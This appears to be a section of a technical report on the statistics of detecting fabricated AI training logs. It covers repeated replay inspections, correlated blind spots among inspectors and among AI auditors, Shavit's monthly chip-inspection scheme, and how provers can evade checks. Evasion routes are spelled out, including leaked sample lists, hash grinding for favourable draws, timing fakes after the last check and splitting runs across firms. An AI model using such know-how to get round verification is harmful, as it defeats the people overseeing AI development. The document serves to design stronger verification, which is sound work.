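Two inspections that each have a 90% chance of detecting the fabrication have a 99% chance together, and five that each have a 50% chance have a 97% chance together. This requires the prover to have committed to the whole log before the first draw.

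Under the binomial formula, replays add up exactly. Since (1 − f)^100 × (1 − f)^200 = (1 − f)^300, it makes no difference whether one inspector makes all 300 draws or two inspectors share them. Drawing without replacement changes this slightly. Suppose the invented log of 1,000 segments contains ten fakes. One inspection of 100 segments misses them all with probability

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) = 0.347

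Three independent inspections all miss the fabrication with probability 0.347³, or 4.2%, so together they detect it 95.8% of the time. A single sample of 300 different segments misses it with probability (700/1,000) × … × (691/991), or 2.8%, and so detects it 97.2% of the time.

The difference comes from overlap. Three samples of 100 contain only 271 different segments on average, and a pooled sample of 271 does as well as the three inspections. The loss nearly disappears in longer logs, because 300 draws from 100,000 segments rarely repeat one. The loss is largest when the inspectors replay much of the log. If replay always exposes a fake, two teams that divide the log between them are certain to find a single fake, but two teams that each replay a random half find it only 75% of the time.

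False alarms combine as well. If each of three inspections wrongly rejects 5% of honest logs, the three together reject 14%.

### When separate teams are worth the loss

Teams that can agree on one list of 300 segments should usually draw it together and divide it. This holds even if one of three teams reports a pass without replaying anything. The other two then replay 200 segments from the joint list and catch at least one of the ten fakes 89.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% if they had drawn separately.

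Separate draws are better when the prover might learn a list before it commits to the log. A prover who knows the joint list can put its fakes elsewhere and always escape. If it knows only one team's list, the other two teams can still catch it. Suppose each list has a 5% chance of leaking early, independently of the others. The joint sample then misses the fakes with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or 7.6%. The three separate inspections all miss them with probability (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.347)³, or 5.5%. In this example, separate draws are better once the chance of a leak exceeds about 2%.

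Each additional team also gives more people access to the prover's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a government may guard its AI code and weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons, and it proposes re-running declared work in a single data centre that both sides trust. In the version Shavit describes, the verifier supplies hashes of the files it wants checked, the prover supplies the files, and the centre reports only whether the check passed. Several governments could each draw their own segments and have them checked at the same centre. Their draws would be independent, but a fault in the centre would affect every government's results.

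Extra inspectors add nothing to the sample if they all replay the same segments. Su and colleagues use a committee in which every member replays the same sampled segments, and the log passes if a majority votes to accept it. A committee of three with a sample of 100 does 300 replays and still detects the ten fakes only 65.3% of the time. The vote protects against a faulty or dishonest member, but it can weaken detection. If each member's replay independently exposes a fake only 30% of the time, a majority of three will detect it 22% of the time. Letting any one member reject the log would raise that to 66%.

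Donaghy and colleagues want volunteers to certify individual steps of their published run until all 80,957 are checked. If 80,957 volunteers each picked one step at random, about 37% of the steps would go unchecked, and covering every step would take roughly 960,000 random picks. With a shared list of steps still to check, 80,957 replays are enough.

### What breaks independence

The product formula fails when a miss by one inspection makes the others more likely to miss too. The simplest cause is a shared random seed, the number from which a computer generates its draws. If three teams feed the same public random number into the same sampling program, they all draw the same 100 segments and the detection probability stays at 65.3%. The teams can avoid this by hashing the public number together with a different label for each team. Xia and colleagues use separate labels the same way to keep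 the two parts of a single sample apart. Anyone can still recompute the draws and confirm that each team replayed the segments it should have.

Shared replay software is harder to avoid. The volunteers who check the run by Donaghy and colleagues may use Nvidia chips, Apple computers or ordinary processors, but they all rely on one library, RepOps, for the calculations. If a flaw in it made a false step look correct, every volunteer would miss the step, however many there were. RepOps follows public rules, so a second team could write its own program to those rules and expect bit-for-bit identical results.

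A second program may still share errors with the first. Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs written independently to one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent (described in Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*). One explanation is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly.

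All of these causes can leave the inspectors with a common blind spot. Let g be the probability that the prover's fakes are invisible to every inspector, for example because they stay within a tolerance that all of them use. With probability g, the fabrication escapes however many inspections there are. Otherwise it escapes only if every inspection misses it by chance, so

β = g + (1 − g) × β₁ × β₂ × … × βₘ

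The second term shrinks with each inspection, but the total can never fall below g. The table applies this to inspections of 100 segments in the example with ten fakes.

| Inspections | Miss probability, no blind spot | Miss probability, g = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Three inspections no longer reach 95% detection, and 99% is out of reach for any number of them.

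Using a second tool for some of the inspections lowers the limit. Six inspections with one tool that has a 2% blind spot miss the ten fakes 2.2% of the time. If three of the six instead use another tool with its own independent 2% blind spot, each group of three misses with probability 6.1%, and both groups miss with probability 0.061², or 0.4%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the same limit for AI agents that audit other AI agents. An auditor built on the same model as the system it checks tends to share that system's mistakes. In their example, the system and each auditor miss a fault 10% of the time. If an auditor's misses are independent of the system's, the fault gets past both 1% of the time. One such auditor therefore lets fewer faults through than any number of auditors that share with the system a blind spot covering more than 1% of faults.

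They also work out how much correlated auditors are worth. If the misses of m auditors have a correlation ρ between any two of them, the panel is worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. They apply this to a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges is worth only 2.3 independent ones. In their model, this correlation corresponds to a common blind spot of up to 4.6%.

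The judges in that study scored text, whereas replay is a mechanical comparison, so the result is a poor guide to g for training logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer to audits indicative. The 2% in the example is an assumption. A verifier with no estimate of g should not rely on a product of several small miss probabilities.

### Inspections spread over time

A verifier may want to check a long run while it is in progress, because this finds fabrication sooner and saves storage. In the scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, the prover commits the checkpoints of each epoch, learns which of them the verifier wants, and deletes the rest. For their small models, this cut peak checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

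As they point out, if the verifier reveals a fixed total of draws epoch by epoch, the prover can fabricate safely after the last one. When the verifier draws n of N segments, the last one in the run is on average number n(N + 1)/(n + 1). For ten draws from 83 segments, the size of their cat-and-dog runs, this is about segment 76, which leaves between six and seven segments after it. The prover learns of the last draw only after committing that epoch, so it can safely fabricate somewhat fewer segments than this.

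The verifier can prevent this by drawing a fresh sample from every epoch, in proportion to its length. Suppose an epoch has Nₑ segments, and the verifier replays nₑ of them, where nₑ/Nₑ = n/N in every epoch. The prover puts Dₑ fakes into the epoch and commits before the draw. By the product form of the hypergeometric formula, all of them escape with probability

(1 − nₑ/Nₑ) × (1 − nₑ/(Nₑ − 1)) × … × (1 − nₑ/(Nₑ − Dₑ + 1))

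No factor is larger than the first, which is 1 − n/N, so the product is at most (1 − n/N)^Dₑ. Earlier draws give the prover no information about the next one, so this limit holds in every epoch, whatever has happened before. Multiplying over all epochs adds the exponents, and the miss probability for D fakes in total is

β ≤ (1 − n/N)^D

For example, the invented log might consist of ten epochs of 100 segments, with 30 replays in each. A prover who puts one fake into every epoch escapes with probability 0.7^10, or 2.82%, which is exactly the limit. If it puts all ten into one epoch, the probability falls to 2.3%. A single draw of 300 segments after the end of the run would miss all ten fakes 2.77% of the time, so checking during the run barely lowers the chance of detection.

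The verifier has to keep sampling the same proportion of segments after clean results. If it cut its sample from 30 to 10 segments per epoch after five clean epochs, a prover could wait and spread its ten fakes over the last five epochs. All ten would go undetected about 35% of the time.

Epochs can also be too short for a proportionate sample. Ten draws over 25 epochs average 0.4 draws per epoch, but the verifier can only replay whole segments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with probability n/N instead, which gives a miss probability of exactly (1 − n/N)^D.

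### Monthly inspections of AI chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal is a worked example of repeated inspection with imperfect sensitivity, though it samples chips instead of segments. AI chips save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random times, and inspectors visit a random sample of chips in every 30-day period. They detect a forbidden training run if a sampled chip holds a snapshot from it.

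In the notation used here, N is the number of chips the prover owns, D the number that take part in the forbidden run, and f = D/N. The sensitivity q is the chance that such a chip has saved a snapshot. With n chips sampled in each of m periods, the miss probability is

β = (1 − fq)^(nm)

and the inspectors need

n ≥ ln β / (m · ln(1 − fq))

chips per period. Shavit's main text has the inequality in this direction. The last line of the derivation in the appendix has it reversed, which is evidently a slip.

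For a run the size of GPT-3, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The run takes 3.14 × 10²³ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ a second, so the run takes about 3,640 chip-days, or 9.97 chips for a year.
2. A prover with 100,000 chips therefore uses a fraction f of 0.00997% of them.
3. A chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that it has saved at least one in 30 days is q = 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.
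4. This makes fq about 0.0000948. For β = 10%, ln 0.1 / ln(1 − 0.0000948) is about 24,300 inspections over the year.

That is about 2,000 chips a month. One month's inspection catches the run only 17% of the time, but a year of monthly inspections catches it 90% of the time. A test with perfect sensitivity would need about 5% fewer inspections. The formula slightly underestimates the chance of detection, because snapshots accumulate and a chip inspected in the second month is more likely to hold one than a chip inspected in the first. However, snapshots from before the run passed the permitted size don't show a violation, so the 90% applies to a run that continues for another 3.14 × 10²³ operations past the limit.

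A prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer, as long as the inspectors keep up their monthly sample. With five chips for two years instead of ten for one, each inspection is half as likely to find a chip from the run, but there are twice as many inspections. Shavit varied the stretching up to a factor of 100 and the share of chips in the run up to 20%, and the detection probability never fell by as much as 5%. In the least favourable case, it drops from 90% to about 87%. In the GPT-3 example, the change is too small to notice, and the run would take a century. Shavit also proves that using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

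Splitting the run among several owners is a more serious problem. Suppose each of five firms has 100,000 chips and contributes two of the ten chips. Inspectors who check 24,300 chips a year at only one firm catch the run 37% of the time. If they check that many at each of the five, the miss probabilities of 63% multiply to 10%, which restores 90% detection but requires inspecting about 121,500 chips a year. Shavit suggests that an international inspectorate treat all the world's chips as one stockpile, which he considers feasible only for the largest runs. For a run of 10²⁵ operations and a stockpile of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculates 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors at 1,000 chips each.

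These numbers can't serve as sample sizes for a training log. A sampled chip leads the inspectors to a run, but they still have to replay segments to check whether the prover's account of the run is true.

### When the prover gets several tries

Repeated attempts help the prover in the same way that repeated inspections help the verifier. If a fabricated log passes with probability β and the prover can start again unseen after each failure, at least one of m attempts passes with probability

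1 − (1 − β)^m

and the expected number of attempts until one passes is 1/β. At 95% detection the prover needs 20 attempts on average, and it has a better than even chance after 14. At 99% it needs 100.

These numbers protect the verifier only if the prover can't easily make many attempts. If the draw depends only on the log's root hash, the prover can change one meaningless character in a checkpoint record, recompute about ten hashes, and see a new draw. Even if only one draw in a million is harmless to the prover, finding one takes about ten million hashes, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. Xia and colleagues therefore draw only after the auditor has acknowledged a specific commitment, and the auditor and the company agree in advance which public random number to use.

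When the checks happen during training, a trainer can abandon the run as soon as a check catches a fake. Liu and Sharma argue that this is impractical in their system because, with 1% of steps checked, a cheat would need 1/0.01, or 100, full training runs on average before one passed. But the formula gives an expected 1/0.99^k attempts for a run with k invalid steps, since such a run passes with probability 0.99^k if a check always exposes an invalid step.

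| Invalid steps | Chance that one run passes | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 458 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 23,000 |

The statement is right only for about 458 invalid steps. 1/0.01 is the average number of steps from one check to the next, and it does not depend on how much the trainer fakes. In the earlier example of 256 undeclared text sequences, a trainer who puts one in each of 256 steps needs about 13 attempts, while a trainer who packs them into four steps nearly always succeeds on the first attempt.

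The attempts don't have to be full training runs either. If the 458 invalid steps come at the beginning, the trainer can stop at the first check that hits one and start again. On average, it runs about 9,900 steps before 458 in a row go unchecked, which adds about a tenth to the compute for a run of 100,000 steps. Retrying invalid steps near the end takes much more compute, because each new attempt has to repeat the long honest part first.

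Liu and Sharma's proof does not depend on the figure of 100. It assumes that the verifier issues a single-use number for each run and registers one attempt under it. That number is included in the log and used in the random selection of steps, so the trainer can't transfer a finished log to another registration. A run that the trainer breaks off counts as rejected, so a trainer who sees a check coming gains nothing by stopping. Honest trainers' runs also crash, and the system saves the state of the verification so that it can continue after a lost connection.

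The rule limits each registration to one attempt, but a trainer could register again and start a new run, so the verifier has to limit registrations or publish failures. Nguyen and colleagues record every submitted training plan and its verdict in a permanent ledger, so a reader can see how many attempts came before the accepted one. A verifier who allows m attempts can also make each inspection stricter. If each inspection misses the fabrication with probability β, the chance that a cheat passes at least one is at most m × β, so five attempts at 99% detection give a cheat just under a 5% chance of passing. For a log with 1% fabrication, 99% detection takes 459 replays per attempt, instead of the 299 needed for 95%.
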